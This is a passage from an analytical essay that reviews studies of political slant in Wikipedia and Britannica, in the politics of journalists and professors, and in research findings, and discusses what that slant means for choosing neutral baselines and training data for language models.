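Linus's law, a saying among programmers, is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at some software, someone will spot each fault. Greenstein and Zhu (2016), in *Open Content, Linus’ Law, and Neutral Point of View*, asked whether the same is true of political slant in Wikipedia. Articles with more contributors were more neutral, which supports a narrow version of the law. But they found no support for a broad version, since most articles received little attention and changed only mildly from their initial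 slant.

The result partly supports people who defend Wikipedia by pointing to its open editing. It suggests that an examiner who wants a neutral Wikipedia article as a baseline should choose one that many people have edited, such as an article on a president, over one on an obscure state official.

It is less certain whether revisions reduce slant. Greenstein and Zhu noted in 2012 that less slanted articles might also attract more revisions. Chance may play a part too, because heavily revised articles tend to contain more code phrases, and the measured bias of even a perfectly balanced writer falls as phrases accumulate. To separate these explanations, researchers would need something that brought new editors to an article for reasons unrelated to its slant, such as a link from Wikipedia's front page.

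### Wikipedia and *Britannica* on the same topics

Comparing Wikipedia with another encyclopedia avoids some of these difficulties, because a topic that attracts Democratic phrases should attract them in both. *Britannica* is useful for this because its editors consult experts and cut articles to a set length, whereas Wikipedia's volunteer writers face almost no limit on space.

For the 2018 study, Greenstein and Zhu collected both encyclopedias' online articles on 8 June 2012. They matched 3,918 pairs on American politics and checked by hand that each pair covered the same subject. This time they counted articles without code phrases as zero.

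| | Wikipedia | *Britannica* |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one code phrase | 73% | 34% |
| Average number of code phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Average length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Average slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic, Wikipedia slightly more so, and Wikipedia's average bias was twice *Britannica*'s. Articles on government, 30% of the pairs, accounted for about three-quarters of the overall gap in slant, averaging −0.14 in Wikipedia and −0.05 in *Britannica*. Across the remaining pairs, Wikipedia was only about 0.01 more Democratic. Wikipedia also leaned further left on civil rights, education and corporations, and further right on immigration, although the evidence for corporations and immigration is weak. In the other 18 of the 23 topics, the difference in slant was too small to distinguish from chance. There were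 only 13 pairs on abortion and nine on guns, too few to learn much about either topic.

Length accounts for much of the difference between the encyclopedias. When Greenstein and Zhu compared the articles in each pair and controlled for length, the gap in slant shrank from 0.036 to 0.013 and the gap in bias from 0.074 to 0.023. Both remaining gaps were larger than chance would explain. Doubling an article's length was associated with about 0.02 more bias.

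More heavily revised articles were less biased, but this relationship was weaker than the one between length and bias. Among Wikipedia articles of the same length, those with twice as many revisions or twice as many contributors had about 0.01 less bias. If that pattern held, it would take about five times as many revisions to remove the gap with *Britannica* that remains after allowing for length. The average article in the sample already had 1,924 revisions by 839 contributors. Revision also tends to add text, and an article with twice the revisions and twice the length had more measured bias. Greenstein and Zhu reasonably conclude that heavy revision can bring Wikipedia's bias close to *Britannica*'s, and that most articles are not revised enough for this to happen.

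They checked whether some peculiarity of the data could explain the results, and each time obtained similar ones:

- They removed 105 pairs in which one article was exceptionally long.
- They removed 50 pairs in which a title contained a code phrase, since an article repeats its own title.
- They used only the 638 phrases for which their copy editor had found alternatives.
- They used only the 2,855 topics that had an article in *Britannica*'s 2001 edition. Wikipedia was founded that year, so *Britannica*'s editors could not have been reacting to it.

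The third check matters most for the debate about bias because it excludes names that both parties have to use, such as "Saddam Hussein", so the result does not depend on them. But all four checks rely on phrases from the same Congress, and none compares the scores with readers' opinions of the articles.

### Bias per article and bias per word

The comparison reverses when Greenstein and Zhu divide each article's bias by its length. Wikipedia averages 0.07 per 1,000 words and *Britannica* 0.15. Greenstein and Zhu describe this result inconsistently. They write in the abstract that bias per word "hardly differs" and in the introduction that Wikipedia is slightly less biased, but their table shows Wikipedia with about half of *Britannica*'s bias per word, a difference well beyond chance.

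An invented example shows how bias per article and bias per word can differ. The same team writes two encyclopedias and uses one code phrase, worth −0.2, in every 4,000 words. The first encyclopedia has articles of 4,000 words, so each contains a phrase and has a bias of 0.2. The second covers the same topics in 1,000 words each, so only one article in four contains a phrase, and the average bias is 0.05. The first is four times as biased per article, but both have a bias of 0.05 per 1,000 words.

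The real encyclopedias show a similar pattern. An article without a code phrase has a bias of zero, so dividing the average bias of all articles by the share that contain a code phrase gives the average bias of those that do. It is about 0.19 for Wikipedia (0.14 divided by 0.73) and 0.21 for *Britannica* (0.07 divided by 0.34). Articles that used partisan language were therefore about equally slanted in both encyclopedias, and Wikipedia's overall average was higher almost entirely because a larger share of its articles used such language.

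The size of *Britannica*'s disadvantage per word comes largely from how Greenstein and Zhu averaged it. They calculated a figure for each article and then averaged the figures, which gives a 100-word entry as much weight as a 10,000-word essay. A single phrase in a very short entry produces a very high score per word. Dividing each encyclopedia's average bias by its average length avoids this problem and gives 0.034 per 1,000 words for Wikipedia and 0.039 for *Britannica*. By that calculation, the abstract's "hardly differs" is about right.

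Dividing by length is also questionable. An article's score is already an average over its phrases, so printing the same text twice would halve its slant per word without changing its slant or making it fairer.

Which measure is more relevant depends on how much of an article someone reads. For someone who reads the whole article, it is the measure per article. That reader sees an average of six code phrases in Wikipedia and two in *Britannica*, though the Wikipedia text is more than twice as long. The rate per word is more relevant for someone who reads only the first few paragraphs.

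Neither average gives the measure that a developer training a language model needs. A long article supplies more training text than a short one, so the natural measure is to count the Democratic and Republican code phrases across the whole encyclopedia and compare the totals. The published averages allow only part of this calculation. The 3,918 Wikipedia articles contain about 16 million words and 24,000 code phrases, and their *Britannica* counterparts contain about 7 million words and 8,000 code phrases. Code phrases are about equally rare in both, at between one and two per 1,000 words, so a model trained on both sets would get more of them from Wikipedia mainly because its articles contain more text.

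These figures give developers little reason to expect a more neutral model from using *Britannica* instead of Wikipedia. They support the critics' view that Wikipedia leans left of Congress, but they also show that *Britannica*, written under expert supervision, leaned the same way and used partisan phrases nearly as often.

### Whether editors work on articles they disagree with

Greenstein and colleagues use a simple model of a crowd to show that an article's slant can settle off-centre because contributors arrive at random. They also work out what happens when contributors choose their articles. If people add only to articles they already agree with, an article that starts out Democratic settles at −D/2, halfway to the Democratic extreme, and one that starts out Republican settles at R/2. If people prefer articles they disagree with, Republicans add to a Democratic article until its slant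 crosses zero, and then Democrats do. The slant settles near zero even when one side's extreme is further from zero than the other's.

To find out which kind of contributor Wikipedia has, Greenstein and Zhu studied nearly 11 million edits to 70,305 political articles by about 2.9 million contributors. They scored an article before and after each edit, and defined a contributor's slant as the average change in score from their edits. Someone whose edits moved articles to the left counted as a Democrat. For 92.6% of contributors the average change was zero, often because they never added or removed a code phrase.

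Contributors with a slant were 8% more likely to edit an article that leaned the other way than one that leaned their way. The pattern held when the researchers counted only each person's first edit to an article, which rules out edit wars as the cause. On energy, tax and homeland security, however, contributors on both sides tended to edit articles that already leaned their way.

Contributors also became more neutral over time, and those who worked on the most biased articles did so fastest. A simulation based on past changes suggested that an extremely Democratic contributor would need ten years to have a more than 50% chance of being neutral, and an extremely Republican one would need eleven. The study later appeared in the journal *Management Science* as *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*.

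This may not be strong support for Yasseri's description of Wikipedia as "self-correcting", because there are reasons to doubt that the measure captures contributors' politics. Edits to a slanted article will often appear to oppose its slant, whatever the editor's politics. Suppose an article has a single code phrase, worth −0.4, and an editor adds a milder Democratic phrase worth −0.1. The article's average rises to −0.25, so the method records a Republican edit to a Democratic article, although the editor added Democratic language. An editor who deletes the paragraph containing the original phrase, perhaps because it is badly written, also counts as a Republican.

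The published figures fit this suspicion. The tendency to edit opposing articles was about nine times as strong among editors who had made only one edit as among the most active tenth. For those with one edit, that edit is the only evidence of their politics. The effect remained when the researchers dropped extremely slanted articles, but that check does not remove the problem, because the same arithmetic applies to moderate ones.

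Contributors' political direction was also unstable. Greenstein and colleagues split each person's time on Wikipedia into halves. Of those whose edits were Democratic on balance in the first half, 75% were neutral in the second, 14% were still Democratic and 11% had become Republican. The figures for Republicans were almost the same in reverse. A contributor who started on one side was nearly as likely to switch sides as to stay, which is hard to explain if the scores reflect lasting political beliefs. Some of the movement towards neutral may be due to chance changes in wording that were not repeated.

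The researchers compared the scores with real votes by tracing 53,922 edits by logged-out users to American counties. Edits from more Republican counties leaned slightly further right. The link was unlikely to be due to chance, but county votes accounted for only about 0.01% of the variation in contributors' slant.

The same caution applies to the study's count of 19,434 Democratic contributors and 19,518 Republican ones in 2010. Random changes in wording would also produce near-equal numbers, so the count is not strong evidence against critics who say the left runs Wikipedia. Democrats made about one and a half times as many edits overall.

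### How other writers report the studies

Several summaries overstate or oversimplify the studies' findings. About 40% of the 70,668 articles contained at least one code phrase, but Wikipedia's volunteer newsletter, The Signpost (2012), reported this as the share with "a statistically significant bias". Greenstein and Zhu did not test whether any single article's slant was statistically significant, and such a test would mean little for an article with only one or two code phrases.

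Of the articles, 60% contained no code phrases, and Greenstein came to think that such articles were probably neutral. But press coverage reposted by Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian site about the media, stated that "only a handful" were politically neutral. Wikipedia's own article on its ideological bias, as archived in 2022, gave the sample as 28,382 articles. That is the correct number for the average of −0.09, but it doesn't show that a larger group had no measurable slant.

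Price (2015) posted a summary of the *Britannica* comparison for librarians that gives the difference on civil rights as "3 percent". The study's figure is 0.03 on the slant index, which does not mean that Wikipedia's articles were 3% more biased. According to the summary, other topics lacked enough data to identify bias. That is true of guns and abortion, but the data on foreign policy show close agreement, with the two encyclopedias having the same average slant to two decimal places across 524 pairs.

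The Signpost also objected, more seriously, that an international encyclopedia has no reason to reproduce the range of opinion in the US Congress. It quoted Jimmy Wales, who in 2006 called it "preposterous" to think that neutrality required Wikipedia's contributors to match the American population. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) repeated the point and described the Congressional Record as the studies' "gold standard of unbiased language".

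That description is a little unfair, because Greenstein and Zhu used speeches in Congress to identify partisan phrases and did not treat the speeches as unbiased. They also limited the sample to American politics, although it included subjects such as the Iraq War that concern other countries just as much. The objection is strongest against the claim that Wikipedia was 0.09 to the left of neutral, and weaker against the gap in slant between Wikipedia and *Britannica*, which does not depend on the zero point.

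### The age and range of the evidence

The phrases come from the Congress of 2005, and the copies of Wikipedia from 2011 and 2012. When Greenstein explained the method in 2012, his examples of partisan phrases included "Obamacare" and "death panels", which could not have been on the 2005 list. An article on the health care law could therefore have been full of current party language and still have scored zero.

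If contributors seemed to grow more neutral only because the phrases were going out of use, the trend should have appeared after 2005. Greenstein and colleagues repeated the analysis without the later years and still found the trend. This supports their finding, but the analysis still misses slant expressed in phrases that politicians invented later.

The data also predate much of what critics now complain about, including the 2017 vote against the *Daily Mail* and the 2018 table of sources. A copy of Wikipedia from 2011 cannot show whether those decisions moved articles to the left. The studies do not cover Wikipedia in other languages, or articles that never mention either American party by name, such as many on religion, history or sex.

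Later researchers have used other methods. The Signpost's 2023 newsletter describes a 2017 paper that compared Wikipedia's coverage with that of liberal and conservative magazines, such as *Mother Jones* and *National Review*, and found Wikipedia biased against conservative topics by that standard. Rozado's 2024 report measured the emotional tone of the words around political terms, and Bayer (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, judged it ample evidence of a "mild to moderate" lean to the left. Both studies agree with Greenstein and Zhu about the direction of the lean, but neither counted the language of a recent Congress in a recent copy of Wikipedia, so they cannot show whether the lean of −0.09 has grown or shrunk since 2011.

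## What the politics of journalists and professors show about what they publish

Greenstein and Zhu looked for slant in the words of a text. Critics of the press and the universities often point to the writers' politics instead, as Rozado did when suggesting why ChatGPT leaned left. Surveys and voter records leave little doubt that far more American journalists and professors support the Democrats than the Republicans. It is harder to tell how much their politics affect what they publish, and researchers disagree.

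### Journalists' party affiliation

In 1971 the sociologist John Johnstone began a series of national surveys of American journalists, which David Weaver, Cleve Wilhoit and later Lars Willnat continued. For the latest survey, they questioned 1,600 journalists online in early 2022. Just over 36% called themselves Democrats, 3.4% Republicans and 52% independents, according to the Newhouse School at Syracuse University, where Willnat works.

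| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats per Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 35.5% | 25.7% | 1.4 |
| 2013 | 28.1% | 7.1% | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 36% | 3.4% | 10.6 |

The Washington Times (2023) reports that 18% of journalists were still Republicans in 2002. The Democratic share was almost the same in 2022 as in 1971, so the long-term change is that fewer journalists call themselves Republicans. The school's announcement says the Republican share has fallen by about six percentage points since 2013, but the drop from 7.1% to 3.4% is less than four points.

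The full results of the latest survey in the series appeared only in June 2026, in the book *The American Journalist Under Attack* (Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit, 2026). According to its foreword, the sample is as close as possible to representative of the country's roughly 86,000 full-time journalists.

The public is much more evenly divided than journalists are. In Pew Research Center surveys, 29% of adults called themselves Democrats and 30% Republicans in 2022, compared with 29% and 28% in 2026 (Nadeem, 2026, *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*). Education can explain only a small part of the imbalance among journalists. Journalists are better educated than the public, and more educated people are more likely to support the Democrats. But even among Americans with a postgraduate degree, 61% support or lean towards the Democrats and 34% the Republicans, which is fewer than two Democrats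 for each Republican.

### Professors' party affiliation

In *Faculty Voter Registration in Economics, History, Journalism, Law, and Psychology* (2016), Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein looked up the voter registration of 7,243 professors at 40 leading universities. They found 3,623 registered Democrats and 314 registered Republicans, or 11.5 Democrats for each Republican. The ratio was 4.5 in economics, 8.6 in law, 17.4 in psychology, 20 in journalism and communications, and 33.5 in history.

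Neil Gross and Solon Simmons surveyed 1,417 professors about their politics for *The Social and Political Views of American Professors* (2007). The respondents came from many fields and a wide range of institutions, including community colleges. About 44% called themselves liberal and 9% conservative, and most of the rest were moderates. By party, about 51% were Democrats and 14% Republicans. Among social scientists, liberals outnumbered conservatives by 58% to 5%, while business departments had slightly more conservatives than liberals.

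That survey dates from 2006. In a 2020 study of voter registration, Langbert and Sean Stevens found 8.5 Democrats for each Republican among 12,372 professors at leading colleges. Among professors who had donated to only one party's federal candidates or committees, the ratio of Democratic to Republican donors was about 95 to one.

When academic work is the baseline, a chatbot's answer about the effects of a minimum wage is compared with what economists have written, and its answer about the causes of the Civil War with what historians have written. Historians were seven times as politically lopsided as economists in the 2016 study, so a figure for academia as a whole may be a poor guide to the politics of the people who wrote the relevant sources.

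### What a ratio of Democrats to Republicans leaves out

Half of the professors were Democrats and 4% were Republicans. The other 46% belonged to no party or a minor one, or the researchers could not find or identify them in the records. The ratio of 11.5 to one leaves out that 46%. Among the Democrats and Republicans alone, 92% were Democrats.

The same thing happens with the 2022 survey of journalists, in which independents were the majority. Many people who call themselves independent vote fairly consistently for one party, so the balance depends on how these journalists lean:

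| Assumption about the 52% who are independents | Democratic side | Republican side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 36% | 3.4% | 10.6 |
| Four in five lean Democratic | 78% | 14% | 5.6 |
| They split evenly | 62% | 29% | 2.1 |

Ratios are also unstable when one group is very small. If one journalist in every hundred had switched from Republican to independent, the Republican share would have dropped from 3.4% to 2.4% and the ratio would have risen from 10.6 to 15, even though the political make-up of the profession would hardly have changed.

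Other ways of counting journalists give lower ratios of Democrats to Republicans. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) matched 10,670 newspaper journalists, about a third of their sample, to voter records. Of these, 51% were Democrats, 27% unaffiliated and 21% Republicans, or 2.4 Democrats for each Republican. Because they matched people by name and state, they will have confused some journalists with other voters of the same name, which makes journalists look more like the public. They also covered only newspapers, and an earlier period, 2013 to 2018.

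The true ratio is therefore uncertain, but all these counts show more Democrats than Republicans. The critics' first premise, that most of these people lean left, holds if "lean" includes independents who usually prefer the Democrats. By party membership alone, Democrats were a minority of journalists in 2022.

### Which candidates journalists choose to cover

Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles ran an experiment to see whether journalists favour candidates who share their politics. They published it in 2020 and describe it in Good Authority, an online publication by political scientists. They sent a survey to more than 13,000 political journalists at American newspapers, and about 13% replied. Among those who gave a party or ideological leaning, eight in ten were on the left. The researchers also estimated journalists' politics from the Twitter accounts they followed, and placed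 the average journalist to the left of Barack Obama.

They then emailed the journalists on behalf of an invented candidate for the state legislature, asking for an interview. They randomly chose whether each journalist heard from a very conservative or a very progressive candidate. Journalists were equally likely to respond to either. Liberal journalists did not favour the progressive, and journalists in areas that had voted heavily for Donald Trump did not favour the conservative.

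This is good evidence against the idea that left-leaning reporters ignore conservatives, because the emails differed only in the candidate's politics and the journalists believed they were making a real decision. Hassell and his colleagues attribute the result to professional norms of balance.

But answering an email is only the first step towards an article. A reporter may agree to interview a conservative and then write a hostile story, or write a fair one that an editor cuts to three paragraphs. A candidate for a state legislature is also an easy case, because fairness in election coverage obviously requires talking to both sides. Editors have no such rule for deciding whether to assign a reporter to police violence or to illegal immigration. Pashler and Heriot argue in *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias* that seeking comment from both sides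 of a dispute does not protect against bias in the earlier decision about which stories deserve coverage.

In the abstract for a December 2018 talk, Hassell (2018) described what seems to be the same survey and experiment but concluded that reporters were more willing to express interest in a candidate who shared their ideology and party, the opposite of the published result. The published result deserves more weight than an abstract for a talk, but if both describe the same data, the finding may depend on how the researchers analysed it.

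In The Conversation, the researchers describe a separate test of how newspapers frame stories. They asked journalists to place their own newspaper and seven well-known outlets on a political scale, then used the ratings of those outlets to correct for differences in how journalists used the scale. This gave them positions for almost 700 newspapers, most of them near the centre. They then collected all the available stories about Trump's first 100 days as president and ran them through a program that scores emotional tone from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Liberal and conservative newspapers differed only slightly in tone, and the article's examples from the left, centre and right all scored close to 50.

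A program that scores emotional words is a crude test of framing. The sentence "Crowds cheered as the judge blocked the president's order" has a cheerful tone but reports bad news for the president. The test also compares newspapers with one another, so it would miss any slant they all share.

### What happens when a journalist changes newspaper

Left-leaning journalists may work for left-leaning newspapers, so a link between a journalist's politics and the slant of their articles could come from the journalist or the newspaper. Boxell and colleagues found that newspapers with a larger share of Republican journalists tended to be further right. To separate the journalist's influence from the newspaper's, they followed journalists who changed jobs.

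The researchers used about 9 million articles by 33,571 writers in 279 American newspapers, published between 2013 and 2018. They scored the articles by training a language model to predict from an article's text whether a Republican or a Democratic politician had shared it on Twitter. The model was 82% accurate on articles it had not seen, with both parties weighted equally. Its classifications also matched those of human readers for more than 70% of the articles the readers found clearly partisan.

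Suppose articles average 0 at one newspaper and 10 at another on a slant scale where higher numbers are further to the right. A reporter who moves from the first to the second will shift by 10 points if they write whatever the editors want, and won't shift at all if they write as before. In the study, journalists quickly shifted by an average of 77% of the gap between their old and new newspapers, or 7.7 points in this example.

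The remaining 23% may overstate the writers' influence, because a newspaper's average slant only roughly measures what its editors want from a particular new reporter, and such errors make the shift look smaller than it is. Boxell and colleagues also caution that journalists may carry their sources, expertise and writing style with them, as well as their political preferences.

They then built a model of how journalists and newspapers agree on slant and pay. In it, journalists account for 10% of the variation in slant between articles. They used the model to estimate that if the profession had equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and unaffiliated people, the average article would move to the right by 0.04 standard deviations. If slant follows a bell curve, an article at the middle of the present range would move only to about the 52nd percentile.

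This is the most direct estimate of how much the politics of newspaper journalists affect the average article, and it is very small. It is probably incomplete, because the model changes who the journalists are but keeps each newspaper's preferred slant fixed. Editors help set that slant, so if a more Republican profession also produced more Republican editors, newspapers might move further than the model predicts. The scale also has no neutral point, so the estimate does not measure how far the average article is from the centre.

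An earlier paper, *Do Journalists Drive Media Slant?* (Srinivasan, 2021), came to almost the opposite conclusion. Srinivasan scored the slant of 500,000 articles by 2,700 journalists at eight outlets, using phrases that distinguish the parties in Congress. The 1,091 journalists who had written for more than one outlet did not, on average, change their slant to match the outlet. Journalists' own politics, which Srinivasan estimated from the politically engaged people who followed them on Twitter, did predict their slant, even among those covering the same kind of subject at the same outlet. A difference in politics as large as that between Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, and Mitt Romney, a Republican one, was associated with a difference in slant as large as that between the average journalist at *The New York Times* and the average journalist at Fox News.

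That would be a large effect, but it is a correlation. People who follow a journalist have usually read the journalist's work, so the writing may influence who follows. *Exploring the Ideological Nature of Journalists' Social Networks on Twitter* avoids this problem by looking at whom 1,000 journalists chose to follow, and reports only a modest correlation between those choices and what the journalists wrote.

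The two studies of journalists who changed outlets conflict less than they seem to. Most of the moves Srinivasan observed were between outlets with similar slant, so the journalists had little to adapt to. Boxell and colleagues suggest that their larger estimate may be explained by their broader sample and their focus on journalists who stayed at the new newspaper for several articles. Srinivasan also found that people who covered politics or wrote opinion pieces adapted almost completely to the outlet. Both studies therefore suggest that the outlet has more influence than the individual writer on political news, which matters most for a political baseline.

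Neither study rules out that outlets get the slant they want by choosing whom to hire. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* recruit in the same city, yet Boxell and colleagues found that the share of Republicans at the *Journal* was about twice as high. In such a case, the staff's politics may result from the newspaper's slant as much as cause it. A newspaper might hire this way to suit its readers, since Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' politics predict a newspaper's slant.

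### Guests on French television and radio

The balance between writer and outlet may be different elsewhere. Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2024) studied French broadcasting from 2002 to 2020 in *Hosting Media Bias*. They measured slant by how much attention programmes gave to guests from different political groups, and found that it differed widely between outlets. An earlier version of the paper describes data on 6.3 million shows and 309,416 guests, including politically active people who were not politicians.

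This measure captures who gets to speak and for how long, a choice that the email experiment in the United States barely addressed. *Political Bias in the Media*, a later version by Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, uses the movements of thousands of journalists between outlets to separate the influence of the person from that of the employer, as the American studies do. Boxell and colleagues summarise the French result as showing that the individual host or journalist explains much of the variation in slant. When they applied a similar method to American newspapers, the journalist explained 8% of the variation, the newspaper 20%, and the tendency of journalists to work at like-minded newspapers another 7%.

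The difference may come from the job as well as the country. A talk show host speaks for an hour with little editing, whereas an editor reviews a newspaper reporter's article before it is published. A figure from American newspapers therefore should not be applied to podcasts, television or another country's press without checking that it holds there.

### Economists' politics and their results

Academics have more freedom than reporters, because no editor assigns their topics and they usually decide how to analyse their data. *Political Language in Economics* (2024), by Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu, tested whether economists' politics show in their papers. The researchers inferred some economists' politics from campaign donations and petitions, found the phrases that best predicted which side an author was on, and used those phrases to estimate the politics of other economists.

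Economists on the left and the right tended to work in different fields. Even within a field, those who estimated the same quantity used different language, and their results differed in the direction that their politics would suggest. One such quantity is the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly reported income falls when tax rates rise. If top earners respond strongly, high tax rates raise less money. The best tax rate on top incomes was 84% using the estimate with the most left-wing authorship and 58% using the one with the most right-wing authorship.

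A standard formula shows how a technical estimate can have such large consequences. The top rate that raises the most revenue is

1 / (1 + *ae*)

where *e* is the elasticity and *a* describes how concentrated top incomes are. With *a* at 1.5, a common value for the United States, a rate of 84% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.13 and a rate of 58% to about 0.48. Someone who reads only one group of authors would come away with a very different idea of what "the evidence" supports.

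The study does not show that politics caused the results. An economist who finds that the rich hardly respond to taxes has a reason to support the party that wants to tax them, so the findings may have shaped the economist's politics. The comparison also uses the two most extreme authors, and most economists fall between them. Economics is also the least politically lopsided of the five fields that Langbert, Quain and Klein examined. An average of its literature will include work from both sides, which is less certain in history or psychology.

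Peer review can add a slant even when authors are careful. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments on this. In the older one, psychologists each reviewed one of two versions of a manuscript. The versions differed only in whether student activists were reported to be better or worse adjusted than other students. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher ratings to the version that favoured the activists. In the newer one, Norwegian researchers rated the same study design higher when its conclusion had left-liberal implications. If reviewers behave like this in practice, and most of them lean left, left-leaning results will be easier to publish than equally good results that favour the right.

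### One set of data and 71 research teams

In Borjas and Breznau's own study, all the researchers had the same data and the same question, which removes one difficulty with the work on economists. The study reuses an experiment by Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke, in which 158 researchers in 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

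On average, teams that favoured immigration reported slightly positive effects (0.014), moderate teams reported slightly negative ones (−0.008), and teams that opposed immigration reported the most negative (−0.019). These differences are small, but they grew when Borjas and Breznau controlled for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size. The gap between supporters and opponents was then 0.085, about the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

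The researchers traced about two-thirds of that gap to combinations of five decisions. For example, a team could measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by the number of people arriving each year, and include all available countries or only some. Each choice was defensible. Only teams that opposed immigration used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only teams that favoured it used the ones that gave the most positive. Other participants rated the designs without seeing the results. On average, they gave moderate teams the highest marks and pro-immigration teams the lowest.

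Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl dispute Borjas and Breznau's finding of ideological bias in immigration research. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), they report that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines in effect removed four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. Once they corrected this, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. In passages quoted in a blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they say they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. They also object that the large gap appears only after the adjustment for discipline, and that the original study gives no good reason for this.

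Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that they see no need to change their conclusions. In an earlier version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) pointed out that their critics had re-examined more than ten studies and never found one that held up, which they took as a possible sign that the critics were biased.

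Both sides can cite many analyses that support them. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their own and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, though by a lenient test of significance. Because each side chose which versions to run, the counts do little to resolve the disagreement. A result that depends on how one codes four teams' disciplines is weak evidence that ideology affects research. It is not good evidence against an effect either, because only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, and a real effect could easily go undetected with so few.

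That shortage is also a fact about the field. According to a City Journal article on the study, fewer than one in ten of the researchers wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted looser ones. Some may also have hidden their views because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

Suppose that Borjas and Breznau are right about the size of the effect. Of the 71 teams, 31 favoured immigration, 31 were moderate and nine were opposed. Supporters' estimates were 0.027 higher than those of moderate teams, and opponents' were 0.057 lower. The actual mix therefore puts the overall average about 0.005 above the moderate teams' average, while equal numbers of all three kinds would put it 0.010 below. Balancing the teams would thus lower the average estimate by about 0.015, a sixth of the gap between supporters and opponents. As with the newspapers, the make-up of the group affects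 the average much less than the gap between its most opposed members might suggest.

Supporters of immigration may also want different answers about how it affects support for the welfare state. Someone on the left may hope that immigration does not weaken that support, while a libertarian who wants both open borders and a smaller state may hope that it does. Researchers' views on immigration laws alone don't show which of these positions they hold.

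### What political composition can tell us about a baseline

The mix of political views among an institution's members is a good reason to check its texts for slant, but a poor measure of that slant. Boxell and colleagues found that *USA Today* had a larger share of Republican journalists than the other big newspapers they compared, yet in 2013 its slant was about the same as *The Washington Post*'s. After the 2016 election, several national newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal*, moved quickly to the left on the study's measure. A newspaper cannot replace most of its staff in a few months, so staff changes cannot explain most of that movement. The newspapers may have changed their approach, or the news itself may have changed.

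In other respects, the political makeup of a profession may understate the slant in what it publishes. The studies that measured slant in news articles compare writers or newspapers with each other, so they would miss any slant that all of them share. For example, every reporter, Republican or Democrat, might rely on the same university experts and treat the same question as settled. When nearly everyone in a group agrees, fewer people will notice a one-sided assumption. Steinsson's account of how one camp of editors came to dominate Wikipedia describes a similar loss of dissent, which a study of individual writers would miss.

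The political makeup of a profession also can't show whether its work is accurate, since specialists who are mostly Democrats may still be right. Critics who cite the partisan ratio have to show where the work is wrong, and defenders who cite professional norms have to show that people follow them on the subject in question, as the email experiment did for interviews with candidates.

A better test would assign the work at random. For journalism, it might run as follows:

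1. Several newsrooms agree to give the same notes, documents and interviews to reporters whose politics the researchers recorded beforehand.
2. Chance decides who gets which story, and whether the editor shares the reporter's politics.
3. Other reporters and editors choose from an identical list of possible stories, which tests selection as well as wording.
4. Readers from both parties, who do not know who wrote an article, rate its fairness, and specialists check its facts against the documents.

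Comparing politically mixed pairs of reporters and editors with like-minded pairs would show whether disagreement within a newsroom matters, which studies of individual movers leave open. Researchers could similarly test academics by giving the same data to teams with different mixtures of views. This test would need many more conservatives than the immigration experiment had, and the teams would have to record every analysis they tried.

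Such a study would have to be large to detect a small effect. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations requires about 16/*d*² items in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.04, the shift that Boxell and colleagues predict a balanced profession would produce, would take about 10,000 articles in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.3, which readers might notice, would take fewer than 200. An experiment with a few hundred articles could therefore establish whether the politics of reporters and editors make a newspaper unfit as a baseline, even if it could not measure a very small effect.

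## How slant passes from the press to Wikipedia and into language models

A newspaper's slant can reach a chatbot directly, if the developer trains the model on the newspaper, or through Wikipedia, whose editors use newspapers as sources. The second route requires that editors cite slanted outlets, that the Wikipedia articles keep some of the slant, and that a model learns it and still shows it after post-training. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly one at a time and with different measures of slant.

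### The news outlets that Wikipedia cites

News outlets supply nearly a third of the citations in English Wikipedia. In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza (2022) took 29.3 million citations from May 2020 and looked up the political lean of the news outlets cited in the Media Bias Monitor. This database scores an outlet by the average politics of its Facebook followers, counting a very liberal follower as −2, a liberal as −1, a moderate as 0, a conservative as +1 and a very conservative one as +2. An outlet whose followers are 20% very liberal, 30% liberal, 30% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative would score −0.45.

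The 4.9 million citations that could be scored averaged −0.51, and most fell between −1 and 0. The lean hardly varied with an article's broad subject.

Yang and Colavizza wondered whether editors accept a liberal lean for the sake of accuracy. If so, the lean should be strongest among the most reliable outlets. They added grades from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for accuracy, and found no clear pattern. Their model gives a lean of −0.65 for outlets with a "high" grade, −0.40 for "very high" and −0.76 for "mixed", before small adjustments for topic. The "mixed" figure may be largely due to *The Guardian*, which has that grade and receives more than half of all citations to very liberal outlets.

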